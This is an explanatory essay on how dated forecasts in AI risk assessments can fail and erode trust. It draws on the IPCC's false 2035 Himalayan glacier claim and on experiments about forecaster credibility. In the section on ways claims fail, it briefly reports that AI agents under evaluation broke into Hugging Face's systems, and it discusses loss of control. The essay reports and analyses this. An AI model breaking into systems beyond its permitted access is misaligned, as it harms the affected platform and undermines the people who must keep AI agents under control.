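# Dated and specific predictions in AI risk assessments, and how a wrong one can damage the whole report

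## What AI risk assessments predict, and how a prediction can go wrong

An AI risk assessment is a report in which appointed experts summarise, for governments, the evidence on what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and what harm it may cause. Most of it describes existing evidence, such as test scores, surveys and accounts of incidents. But governments also want to know what is coming, so the experts make predictions, some of which name a year, a percentage or both. Anyone can see when such a prediction turns out wrong. In the best-known case, from climate science, critics used one false date, 2035 for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers, to attack a report of about 3,000 pages. AI assessments now contain similarly specific claims about biological weapons, the arrival of new capabilities and the loss of jobs.

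### Who writes the assessments

The older model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988. Working scientists write its reports by assessing the published literature, and the IPCC does no research itself. The scientists are divided into three working groups, which cover the physical science of the climate, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Each group spends years on its volume. The IPCC completed six rounds of assessment between 1990 and 2023. Experts and governments review the drafts, and government delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line.

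Tony Oweke once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that bodies of this type depend on a fragile balance between governments' need for assessments that take account of political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political influence. He says an institution that loses this balance also loses its authority.

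AI has two international assessments. World leaders who met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 mandated one of them, the International AI Safety Report. Its first edition came out in January 2025 and its second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for it. A team of more than 30 people writes the text. Subject specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and also to a group of senior researchers, civil-society groups, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers have full discretion over the content, including which comments to take up. The second edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so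 its newest study was already about two months old at release.

The other assessment comes from the United Nations. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) by a resolution of 26 August 2025 and in February 2026 appointed its 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The members first met in March 2026 and had a preliminary report three months later, after more than 60 online meetings. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claims "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. The panel followed it with a brief on a single incident in September and a second brief in November on how countries can build up their own AI capacity. Xinhua covered the second brief in *Frontier models not only route to AI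 capacity* (2026). The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for a UN meeting on AI governance that May, according to the panel's page for its *Preliminary Report*.

So neither AI body has anything like the IPCC's line-by-line approval. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explained in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the UN does not review or approve its findings. This protects the scientists from political editing, but it also means that fewer people with a reason to object read each sentence.

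### Finding, forecast, projection, scenario

Four kinds of statement sit side by side in these reports, often within one paragraph.

A finding is something somebody has already observed or measured. For example, Bengio and colleagues report one study in which AI systems succeeded about 80% of the time on well-specified software tasks that took human experts 30 minutes.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI models would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test.

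A projection describes what will happen if stated conditions hold. For example, the safety report's chapter on capabilities projects that if progress continues at its current rate, by 2030 AI systems will complete well-scoped software tasks that take human engineers several days.

A scenario describes one possible future without implying that it is the likely one. For example, the UN panel cites an economic scenario of full automation but gives no probability for it. In that scenario, output rises roughly tenfold, real wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from around 60% towards zero.

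Projections are the easiest of these to misread, because they depend on a condition. The safety report's projection assumes that a measured trend will continue: the length of task that AI completes at 80% success had doubled about every seven months. If that trend continues from 30 minutes at the end of 2025 to the end of 2029, the length will double nearly seven times in 48 months, reaching some 58 hours, or about seven working days. The UN panel gives a range of four to seven months for the doubling of certain software tasks. Doubling every four months would turn 30 minutes into 2,048 hours over the same period, roughly a full working year. Both calculations are correct for the doubling times they assume. Writing "AI will do week-long projects by 2030" without the condition turns a projection into a forecast that nobody made.

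### Median, mode and calibration

Forecasts of when something will arrive have another pitfall. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster assigns the following probabilities to when some AI capability will arrive.

| Period | Chance that it arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 14% | 20% |
| 2029 | 10% | 30% |
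| 2030 | 8% | 38% |
| 2031 | 7% | 45% |
| 2032 | 6% | 51% |
| 2033–2035 | 13% | 64% |
| 2036–2045 | 18% | 82% |
| Later or never | 18% | 100% |

The mode, or modal forecast, is the single most likely year, here 2028. (The ten years from 2036 to 2045 are more likely in total, but each has a probability under 2% if the total is spread evenly.) The median forecast is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, here 2032. The median is four years later than the mode because a capability cannot arrive before today but can arrive very late or never, and that long tail makes the median later without changing the mode.

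A forecaster may think that 2028 is the most likely year for an event, but that the event doesn't become more likely than not until 2032. If a journalist reports only "2028", the public will probably see that year end without the event, an outcome the forecaster had considered 80% likely. Reporting the median date, 2032, helps only a little, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's median dates pass without the event about half the time.

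A good forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, because one outcome is weak evidence. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study on whether six years' worth of AI progress could happen within two years in the near future. AI forecasting experts put the chance at 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record, put it at 8%. If it does not happen, the experts will have given 80% to what occurred and the superforecasters 92%, which barely distinguishes the two groups. If it does happen, the experts will look better because they gave it two and a half times the probability, but both groups will still have called it unlikely. An assessment that publishes a handful of forecasts a year will need a long time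 to build a record that can be checked for calibration, and until then readers will judge it by individual hits and misses.

### Five ways for a claim to fail

People use "wrong" for five different things that can happen to a specific claim.

Sometimes a claim has no support even when it is published. The glacier date was one such claim, and readers could have found this out long before 2035 by checking the reference. Haste and summarising both cause this kind of error. In the main text of its preliminary report, the UN panel writes that about 60% of US workers in 2018 held jobs of a kind unknown in 1940, and gives a source. The executive summary changes this to over 60% of jobs, with 1945 as the base year and no mention of the United States. Elsewhere the panel cites a median estimate of 1.2% a year for 2030 from a survey of economists and other experts. The main text presents this as AI's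 contribution to productivity, but the footnote presents it as total productivity growth, which would be much less remarkable. The panel's argument does not depend on these small slips, but they show how a claim can lose its support between one page of a report and another without any bad faith.

A prediction can also go wrong when its date passes and the event has not happened. This is what most people mean by a failed prediction, but it is harder to establish than it looks. A forecast that gives an event a 20% chance of happening by 2028 has not failed if 2028 ends without it. A conditional projection has not failed if its condition was not met, for example because investment in computing fell sharply. But a claim that something *will* happen by a given year is wrong if it hasn't happened by then.

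The event can also come much sooner than forecast. The UN panel notes that several AI systems reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. By mid-2026 the best published FrontierMath score was 88%, well above the level that experts had given even odds of being reached by 2030. Forecasters are rarely accused of alarmism when an event comes early, but for a government this may well be a worse error than forecasting the event too soon, because it loses years it had set aside to prepare.

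Unlike a prediction, a finding makes no claim about the future, and it fails when a later study contradicts it. The UN panel compares a decline of roughly 15% in the relative employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data showing effects near zero. It takes the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers one age group and the panel gives no age range for the Danish one, so the two studies may have measured different things.

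Sometimes the later study only seems to contradict the finding, because the two describe different times or use different definitions. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", meaning systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the UN panel concluded that stopping this incident was no assurance that humans can reliably keep AI agents under control today. The two statements are only just compatible. The February statement described systems from 2025, people did stop the agents, and the panel set a lower bar for loss of control, which was that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. A critic can quote the two statements side by side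 without mentioning any of this.

Finally, readers may take a claim as stronger than it was written. The UN panel's claim was about the length of certain software tasks in one study. In the summary line of a Reuters story, as The Express Tribune ran it in *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), this became "AI task complexity" doubling every four to seven months. An odder case is The Jerusalem Post's headline, *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, which probably began with the panel's press release of 1 July. In that release, Bengio said that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

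Officials do this as well as journalists. In the same press release Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN under-secretary-general who coordinates the panel's secretariat, spoke of AI displacing workers and widening inequality where institutions are weak, and called these realities "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The panel itself lists labour-market effects among the questions on which current research supports no clear conclusion. If later evidence on jobs points the other way, people may well remember Gill's statement rather than the panel's.

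### Why a date and a number cut both ways

An assessment could leave out dates. The UN panel did so in its passage on where AI may be heading, which refers to the short, medium and long term without giving years. The panel put early agents that handle real-world tasks in the short term, and self-improving agents and an "exponential acceleration of the technology" in the long term. No future event could show this to be false, but a finance ministry can't use it either, because "long-term" might mean 2029 or 2060. A ministry that has to decide this year on a laboratory that will take four years to build needs to know which.

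Both AI bodies describe what they call the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may get it too late. A date with a probability lets an official weigh those two risks against each other. If a safeguard takes three years to set up, a 10% chance that the danger arrives within that time calls for a different decision than a 60% chance. An official told only that "AI may soon pose risks" can't tell which case applies. Bengio and colleagues made their second edition more specific for this reason, adding forecasts and scenarios to help policymakers see the range of possible outcomes.

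A specific, dated prediction is also easy for an opponent to use against a report. Anyone can check whether something happened by 2027, whereas a specialist needs several days to judge whether a chapter on biological risk weighs its evidence fairly. A dated claim is also easier to quote on its own than a careful paragraph about uncertainty, so it gets repeated in headlines and speeches without its "if" or its probability. The UN panel may note that no member need endorse every point, and the safety report carries a similar disclaimer, but these documents get their authority from the joint backing of 40 experts in one case and more than 100 in the other. A critic can therefore use one wrong date against all of them.

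## How a false date for the Himalayan glaciers entered an IPCC report

The glacier date appeared in the 938-page second volume of the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, which covers the impacts of climate change. On page 493, in a chapter on Asia, the IPCC (2007) wrote that if the present rate of retreat continued, the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" was very high. The next sentence predicted that their total area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The passage cited only a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF.

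### Where the date came from

The two areas are easier to trace than the date of disappearance. In 1996 the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov published an estimate that the total area of the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. In an article on the Himalayas in the Indian environmental magazine *Down to Earth* on 30 April 1999, Mridula Chettri attributed the same two areas to Kotlyakov but gave the year as 2035. In a 2010 letter to *Science*, *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, Cogley, Kargel, Kaser and colleagues concluded from a search of the literature that the IPCC's sentence was a miscopied version of Kotlyakov's. The inference is strong because the areas match exactly, but it rests on a comparison of texts, not on an account from whoever made the error.

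A miscopied year doesn't obviously explain the other 2035, when the glaciers were to disappear. Chettri attributed that date to a study for the International Commission for Snow and Ice. The study's only named author was Syed Iqbal Hasnain, a glaciologist at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi. It remained unpublished and contains no date for the glaciers' disappearance. Banerjee and Collins (2010) compared the documents phrase by phrase in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035*. They suggest that Chettri credited to the study something she thought she had heard from Hasnain in an interview. Fred Pearce, a journalist who had read her article, also interviewed Hasnain and published the date in *New Scientist* later in 1999. WWF cited Pearce's article in 2005.

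Accounts of Hasnain's role conflict. According to Banerjee and Collins, he now disclaims the date. But Mukherjee (2010), writing for Reuters, cited a report in *The Times* that Hasnain acknowledged it as "speculation", which implies that he did say it. Pearce, in a passage quoted by Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics, also reports that Hasnain called the comment "speculative", and adds that he never repeated it in a peer-reviewed journal. Pearce remembers the interview as an exchange of e-mails, so a written record may exist. On either account, no published research supported the date.

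Accounts also differ on which of these documents the IPCC's authors used. Cogley and colleagues trace the sentence about disappearance to the WWF report, which the IPCC cites. Banerjee and Collins think the authors copied *Down to Earth*, and the draft that the IPCC (2006) sent to reviewers supports them. In that draft the paragraph has no reference, and it includes a sentence about glaciers decaying at "rapid, catastrophic rates", a phrase that appears in Chettri's article. The WWF reference appears only in the final version, after a reviewer had complained that the section cited a single source. Banerjee and Collins suggest, and label as speculation, that someone on the writing team looked for a source to fit the unattributed text and found WWF's report on the same subject.

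If so, a reader who looked up the reference would have found the 2035 date in it and might have stopped there. The reader would have had to trace the date two steps further, to *New Scientist* and then to an unpublished study, to learn that nothing supported it. The area figures were a better clue, since the 500,000 figure isn't in the WWF report.

### What arithmetic would have shown

Readers could tell that something was wrong without checking the sources. One paragraph earlier, the IPCC gave the area of the Himalayan glaciers as about three million hectares, or 30,000 square kilometres, close to the 33,000 that Cogley and colleagues give. The prediction has the glaciers shrinking from 500,000 square kilometres, about 15 times their actual area, to 100,000, which is still about three times their actual area. The prediction's two sentences also contradict each other, because glaciers that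 have disappeared by 2035 can't still cover 100,000 square kilometres in that year.

The table beside the paragraph also contained an error. It listed nine measurements of how far the lower end of a glacier had retreated, with the years and the average rate. For the Pindari glacier, the IPCC draft gave a retreat of 2,840 metres between 1845 and 1966 and a rate of 135.2 metres a year. The correct rate is 23.5 metres a year, because somebody had divided by 21 years instead of 121. The other eight rates were calculated correctly, and the highest was 36.1 metres a year, so the wrong one stood out. Chettri's table contains the same mistake and WWF's doesn't, which is further evidence that the draft was based on the magazine, though Banerjee and Collins allow that WWF may have corrected its figure later. The IPCC has since changed the rate in its online table to 23.5.

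The prediction also contradicted its own condition, that the present rate would continue. The same section describes the Gangotri glacier as 30.2 kilometres long and retreating by about 23 metres a year. At that rate it would lose about 640 metres between 2007 and 2035 and take around 1,300 years to vanish. This is a crude check, since glaciers thin as well as shorten and warming can speed up the loss. Still, the difference between 28 years and 1,300 is so large that somebody should have checked the source. Cogley and colleagues made a better calculation from estimates of past ice loss, and found that for the glaciers to be gone by 2035, they would have had to melt 25 times faster after 1999 than they had between 1960 and 1999.

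### What the reviewers asked

Some reviewers had noticed problems with the section. Its second draft drew 12 comments from experts and four from governments, and the IPCC (2006) has published the experts' comments with the writing team's replies. David Saltz of Ben Gurion University wrote: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The team replied, "Missed to clarify this one", and left both sentences in. Poh Poh Wong of the National University of Singapore asked for retreat rates from other regions, because a table of Himalayan glaciers couldn't show that they were retreating faster than the rest. The team replied that it had revised the section, but it didn't add those rates.

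Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University pointed to measurements suggesting that some very large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The team replied that it couldn't get the papers, though other IPCC authors had cited at least one of them. Banerjee and Collins count eight comments to which the team replied that it had revised the text. In five of those cases, the final text was unchanged.

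The Japanese government twice questioned how probable the melting was. In response the team put the word "likely" before "shrink" and left the "very high" likelihood of disappearance alone. In the IPCC's vocabulary of the time, "very likely" had a defined meaning, a probability of 90 to 99%, whereas a likelihood that "is very high" had none. *The Sunday Times* nevertheless told its readers that the IPCC defined the phrase as a probability above 90%. (The InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC's procedures later in 2010, criticised its confidence statements more widely.)

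Georg Kaser, a glaciologist at the University of Innsbruck and a lead author of the IPCC's volume on physical science, says he raised the error in 2006, before publication. It is unclear who received the warning. Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010), a post on a blog critical of mainstream climate science, quotes a *Daily Mail* report in which Kaser says he wrote to Dr Lal, a lead author of the Asia chapter, and urged him to withdraw the claim. Lal says in the same report that he never got the letter.

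The IPCC had people who could have rejected the date at once, but they were writing a different volume, the one on physical science that Kaser worked on. That volume had a 45-page chapter on glaciers, snow and ice, according to RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, and The Independent noted that it never mentioned 2035.

### How the error came out

The claim stood in print for nearly three years. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, and others repeated it in good faith. In November 2009 *Science* reported on a discussion paper from India's environment ministry that found no sign of a Himalayan meltdown. Cogley and colleagues thought that paper had a serious error too, the idea that the glaciers were responding to the climate of up to 15,000 years ago. Mukherjee reports that Jairam Ramesh, the environment minister, said people had accused him of "voodoo science" for questioning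 the IPCC.

That autumn Graham Cogley, a geographer at Trent University in Canada, worked back through the references. Kaser apparently scanned Hasnain's unpublished study at his request and put it online, where anyone could see that it contained no date. RealClimate credits John Nielsen-Gammon with explaining the error in a post that December. *The Sunday Times* covered the story in mid-January, and on 18 January the news agency AFP reported that the IPCC would investigate (Hood, 2010, *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast*).

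Two days later the IPCC (2010) expressed regret that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and had been drafted without properly applying the IPCC's standards of evidence. It stood by its broader conclusion that glacier loss would accelerate during the century and reduce water supplies.

### Why one paragraph did so much damage

The IPCC had not treated the claim as important. It left the claim out of every Summary for Policymakers, although the false figures for glacier area did appear in the longer Technical Summary, with "the 2030s" as the date. Readers gave the claim more weight. MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) called the disappearance of the glaciers a key finding and "one of the most alarming conclusions" of the IPCC.

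In 2010 the predicted date, 2035, was only 25 years off, within the expected lifetime of most readers. A mountain range without ice is easy to picture, and so is the predicted consequence, that hundreds of millions of people would lose a main source of water. The report had also called the likelihood "very high", so the IPCC couldn't reply that it had only mentioned a possibility. The threat to the water supply was overstated too. The Dutch environmental agency later reported that the net annual loss of ice supplied only about 1% of the flow in the region's great rivers, though meltwater matters much more in dry areas such as parts of Pakistan and western China.

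Citing WWF made things worse because critics could present the claim as campaigning that had passed for science, even though WWF may have had little to do with the text.

The timing also hurt the IPCC. A few weeks earlier, hackers had released e-mails between climate scientists, which sceptics read as evidence of slanted research, and the Copenhagen climate summit had disappointed those who hoped for a treaty. Pachauri argued that even if "we slipped up on one number", the overall evidence was unaffected (AFP, 2010). He was right about the evidence, but people who already suspected the IPCC had little reason to take his word for it. The Christian Science Monitor quoted one critic of the IPCC who welcomed the scrutiny but complained that others were using a date in chapter 10 to deny climate change altogether.

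On 28 January the Dutch parliament passed a resolution stating that the IPCC's reliability was now in question. Opinion surveys after 2010 were meant to measure the error's effect on the wider public, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of the e-mails.

### A nearer date that did less harm

The same 2007 report also predicted that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to half by 2020, a much nearer date than the one it gave for the glaciers. *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010), an audit by PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, describes the history of this prediction.

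| | Himalayan glaciers | Rain-fed crops in Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2035 | 2020 |
| Strength of wording | likelihood "very high" | "could", "up to", "some countries" |
| Cited source | campaign group's report | policy institute's report |
| Highest level reached | Technical Summary (the areas only) | Summary for Policymakers |
| Outside review | reviewers saw it and several objected | authors seem to have added it after the last review |
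| PBL's verdict | major error | no error, but a major criticism |

PBL traced the crop claim back through its sources, as others had done with the glacier date. The cited report, from 2003, drew on official submissions by Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, and only Morocco's contained a figure for 2020. It said cereal yields might fall by 50% in dry years and by 10% in normal ones. These figures came from a Moroccan government study that neither PBL nor the IPCC's authors could produce a copy of. The claim about "some countries" therefore rested on Morocco's figure for dry years, yet it had passed line-by-line approval.

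The crop claim was the worse failure in two respects, because it was in the summary that ministers read and reviewers apparently had no chance to object. Yet it never came to represent the IPCC's failings as the glacier claim did, probably largely because of its wording. One very bad harvest in one country would be enough to make it true, and the IPCC's authors told PBL that yields in the three countries had already dropped by nearly 70% in individual years between 2000 and 2006.

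But PBL warned that readers could easily take the sentence to mean that average yields would halve, and a minister who read it that way would have planned for the wrong problem.

### Did the main conclusions survive?

The Dutch environment minister had asked PBL how reliable the eight regional chapters of the impacts volume were, and whether any errors in them affected the IPCC's summary conclusions. PBL couldn't recheck every statement and reference in those chapters, so it took the 32 statements about regional impacts in the 2007 report's highest-level summary and traced each one back through the chapters, in many cases to the scientific papers.

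PBL found one minor error among the 32. The IPCC had projected that climate change would expose 75 to 250 million Africans to greater water stress by 2020. It reached that range by separately adding up the lowest and highest figures for each part of Africa, but those figures came from different runs of a climate model and shouldn't have been added together. The corrected range was 90 to 220 million. PBL also noted that the original figures were for 2025, not 2020.

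PBL criticized seven of the other statements, and seriously criticized three of them, including the crop claim. It had no complaint about the rest, and concluded that the errors did not undermine the IPCC's main conclusions on regional impacts.

PBL found more errors elsewhere in the report. The Africa chapter gave a 50 to 60% fall in the productivity of a fishery, but the source's figure was for extreme winds over the fishing grounds. For Australia, a table in the Technical Summary gave 3,000 to 5,000 more heat-related deaths a year without explaining that most of the increase came from a larger and older population. Warming alone accounted for 300 to 900. Both mistakes made climate change look more harmful than the sources did, and PBL advised future authors to watch for wording that readers might see as making the impacts seem worse.

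The audit also observed that the authors had deliberately chosen mostly negative examples for the top-level summary without explaining why. Martin Parry, who had co-chaired the working group, told the BBC that the audit showed the group's conclusions were "safe, sound and reliable" (BBC News' *Dutch review backs UN climate panel report*). In Scientific American's *Few fishy facts found in climate report*, he questioned the point about emphasis, asking whether the authors should really have stressed "trivial positive impacts".

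PBL was not fully independent of the IPCC. Its staff had contributed to IPCC reports, and it had supplied another error, the statement that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level. (The correct figure is 26%, and another 29% is at risk of flooding from rivers.) The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences supervised the audit to guard against bias. A more important limit is that PBL checked only whether each statement had support in the research available by early 2007, so a prediction could pass and still turn out wrong.

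### How far the comparison with AI forecasts goes

The glacier claim was discredited 25 years before 2035 because there had never been any evidence for it. It is a poor example of experts failing to predict the future, since no expert is known to have worked out the date by any method. Forecasts about AI often do have a method behind them, such as a survey of specialists or a measured trend. A report can describe such a forecast accurately, and the year can still turn out to be wrong.

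Much of what went wrong at the IPCC was therefore poor sourcing. Authors should trace each reference to its origin, redo the calculations, ask the specialists on the other volume, and correct the text when a reviewer finds a contradiction. AI assessments need the same checks, as the UN panel's muddled figures on new kinds of jobs show. Even with these checks, a well-sourced forecast can still get the date wrong.

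However good the evidence is, readers and critics decide for themselves which claims matter, and they focus on near-term, vivid and confidently worded ones, even on page 493. A prediction that AI will help somebody build a biological weapon by a given year will attract that attention wherever it appears in a report. Before publication, authors can also ask PBL's question of which main conclusions would no longer hold if the claim turned out to be false.

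An honest forecast that misses may be harder to defend than the glacier date was. According to RealClimate, the IPCC could repair the chapter by deleting two sentences. For its next report, the IPCC projected that Himalayan glaciers would shrink by 45% by 2100 with 1.8°C of warming and by 68% with 3.7°C, according to Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its "Himalayan Blunder"*. The IPCC could also explain that its authors had broken the rules and promise that they would follow them in future. Forecasters who followed every rule and still missed can't offer that explanation, and can point only to the probability they stated at the time, if they stated one.

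## What a failed forecast does to trust in its source

Psychologists have tested how much stating a probability helps forecasters keep people's trust when a forecast fails. Most give people an invented forecast, tell them the outcome, and then ask how much they trust the forecaster. The results are fairly consistent when something happens that the forecaster had called unlikely. There is much less evidence on confident warnings of harm that turn out to be wrong, which are the errors critics of AI assessments are most likely to focus on.

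### When something "unlikely" happens

Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, gave 291 people a story in which a volcanologist forecasts whether lava from an erupting volcano will travel 3.5 kilometres. One group read that this was "unlikely", another that it had a "20% likelihood", and two more groups read both expressions, in opposite orders. Everyone rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the volcanologist and how knowledgeable the volcanologist seemed, and the researchers averaged the two ratings into a credibility score. The participants then learned that the lava had gone beyond 3.5 kilometres, and rated the volcanologist again.

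The volcanologist lost credibility in all four groups, even though an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The loss was smallest when the forecast said only "20%" and largest when it said only "unlikely". Wording accounted for about 8% of the variation in how far the scores moved (a partial η² of 0.08, which sets aside variation explained by other factors) and 22% of the variation in how correct people thought the forecast had been. Putting "20%" in brackets after "unlikely" helped little, since the volcanologist still lost significantly more credibility than with the number alone. When the number came first, people judged the forecast more correct than when it used only the word. The researchers got the same pattern of ratings from another 300 people.

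In a second experiment, they added ranges. 243 people read that a flood or forest fire was "unlikely" to spread a certain distance, or that it had a 20% or a 10–30% likelihood of doing so. Forecasters who used the word again lost the most credibility (partial η² of 0.09), and those who gave a range did no better or worse than those who gave a single figure. In a third experiment, with 246 people, narrowing the range to 15–25% made no significant difference either.

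The researchers had expected ranges to do better. They cite Joslyn and LeClerc for the idea that ranges may seem more honest because they show uncertainty from the start. They also cite an experiment by Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic in which people blamed a forecaster less for a mistaken forecast of a terrorist attack when it gave a range instead of a single percentage. The evidence on ranges is therefore mixed, but the disadvantage of using a word without a number appeared each time Jenkins and colleagues tested it.

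Expressing forecasts as numbers reduced the loss of credibility but did not prevent it. Every forecast in the third experiment was numerical, yet participants who were weaker at arithmetic lowered the forecaster's credibility score by about 1.1 points in the fire story and 0.6 in the flood story, on a scale from 1 to 5.

After the failed forecast, participants in the volcano experiment said they were slightly more inclined to evacuate the city, and those in the other two experiments said they would pay more for home insurance. The wording of the forecast made no clear difference to either decision. People trusted the expert less but took the hazard more seriously, which makes sense if the expert had understated the hazard. The experiments didn't test a warning of something that never happened, which might well leave people less willing to prepare.

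### Why the word costs more

Some people may take "unlikely" to mean "won't happen". Jenkins and colleagues describe studies in which people looked at a chart of possible flood distances and completed a sentence beginning "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend". They tended to choose a distance longer than any on the chart, which meant it had no chance of occurring.

Another explanation is that phrases differ in which outcome they emphasize. People give "doubtful" and "a small chance" similar probabilities, but "doubtful" emphasizes that the event may not happen, while "a small chance" emphasizes that it may. If the event then happens, "doubtful" has emphasized the wrong outcome.

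In the conference poster *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, Jenkins and Harris tested this with 436 people and another flood. Some read that it was "doubtful" the water would reach a certain distance, or that there was a "small chance" of it, and learned that it had. Others read that there was a "good chance", or that it was "not entirely definite", and learned that the water had stopped short. People judged a forecast less correct when its wording pointed the wrong way. But direction affected the expert's credibility only at high probabilities, where "good chance" did more damage than "not entirely definite". Part of that difference may have come from the probabilities themselves, because people in pilot studies had put "good chance" at 80% and "not entirely definite" at 70%. At low probabilities, "doubtful" was not clearly worse than "small chance", perhaps because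 readers can take "small chance" as pointing either way. Direction therefore doesn't fully explain the penalty for "unlikely".

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) included forecasts that came true as well as ones that failed. In two experiments, with 258 and 601 people, participants read a financial adviser's forecast of whether a company's stock would rise substantially, imagined acting on it, and learned what happened to the stock. Credibility combined their judgments of how accurate the forecast was, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how far they would trust the adviser in future.

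| Forecast of a rise | Outcome | Format with higher credibility | Difference (d), first and second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unlikely", or 20–25% | stock rose, so the forecast failed | number | 0.96 and 0.80 |
| "unlikely", or 20–25% | stock fell, so the forecast came true | word | 0.80 and 0.46 |
| "likely", or 70–75% | either | no significant difference | |

The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, so several of these differences are large.

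The middle row complicates the case for numbers. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 20% chance don't happen four times out of five, and each time the forecaster would have seemed more credible for saying "unlikely" than for giving the number. Weighting the first experiment's differences by how often each outcome should occur gives 0.64 in favour of the word (0.8 × 0.80) and 0.19 in favour of the number (0.2 × 0.96). In the second experiment, where the number was 25%, the totals are 0.35 and 0.20. This calculation is rough, since each participant saw a single forecast, but it suggests that a forecaster who cared only about average credibility over many forecasts would write "unlikely". An assessment that makes few forecasts and has determined critics has more reason to worry about losing credibility when an unlikely event happens than about its average credibility.

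Collins and Mandel also found that people gave little weight to how accurate the stated probability was. They seemed to judge the adviser on an implied recommendation instead. "Unlikely to rise" sounded like advice not to buy, so if the stock rose, the advice seemed bad. Once the researchers accounted for how clear the implied advice was and whether it had turned out to be right, the size of the numerical error was no longer related to the adviser's credibility. In the same experiment, people translated "unlikely" as 48% on average, with wide disagreement, which counts against the idea that they hear it as zero.

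Readers of a risk assessment may similarly treat a forecast that AI is likely to have some dangerous ability by 2028 as advice to spend money on defences now. They may later judge the forecast by whether the defences were needed.

The bottom row of the table matters most for failed warnings. The IPCC called the likelihood that the glaciers would disappear "very high". In Collins and Mandel's experiments, stating the probability as a number did not protect the adviser when a "likely" event failed to happen, and Jenkins and colleagues report the same from their own earlier work. Numbers should therefore help an assessment if it gave a capability a 20% chance of arriving by a certain year and the capability arrived, but there is no sign that they help if it gave 75% to something that didn't happen.

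### Admitting doubt beforehand

A source can also express doubt about evidence it already has. In *When evidence changes* (2024), Dries, McDowell and colleagues asked 800 people to read a statement from a fictitious health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. One version expressed no uncertainty, another mentioned uncertainty without a reason, and the other two gave a reason. According to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), one of those two cited the small number of people vaccinated so far, and the other cited the difficulty of tracking patients' outcomes. The participants then learned that new data did show a link.

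Trust fell less when the authority had admitted uncertainty at the start, and giving a reason for the uncertainty did no apparent harm. The participants were a convenience sample, so the result may not hold for the general public. An experiment by Batteux and colleagues, described in the review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025), gives it some independent support. In that experiment, a vaccine proved less effective than a government representative had said, and trust in the representative fell less among people who had first received an uncertain message.

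Admitting doubt could still do a source more harm than good if it greatly reduced trust whenever the evidence held up. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using statistics on subjects such as unemployment, migration and tigers in India. Some people saw only the figure, others saw it with a numerical range, and others with a verbal statement that it was uncertain. Across four experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the figure (d = −0.15) and made no significant difference to trust in its source. The verbal statement increased perceived uncertainty about twice as much as the range did (d = 0.88 against 0.43) and slightly reduced trust in the source.

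In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison between a range and a bare figure, using COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Again the range left trust in the source unchanged. A second study, with 2,309 people, found equally little effect for projections of future COVID-19 statistics. Nobody in either set of experiments later learned that the figure was wrong, so the results don't show how much giving a range protects trust after an error.

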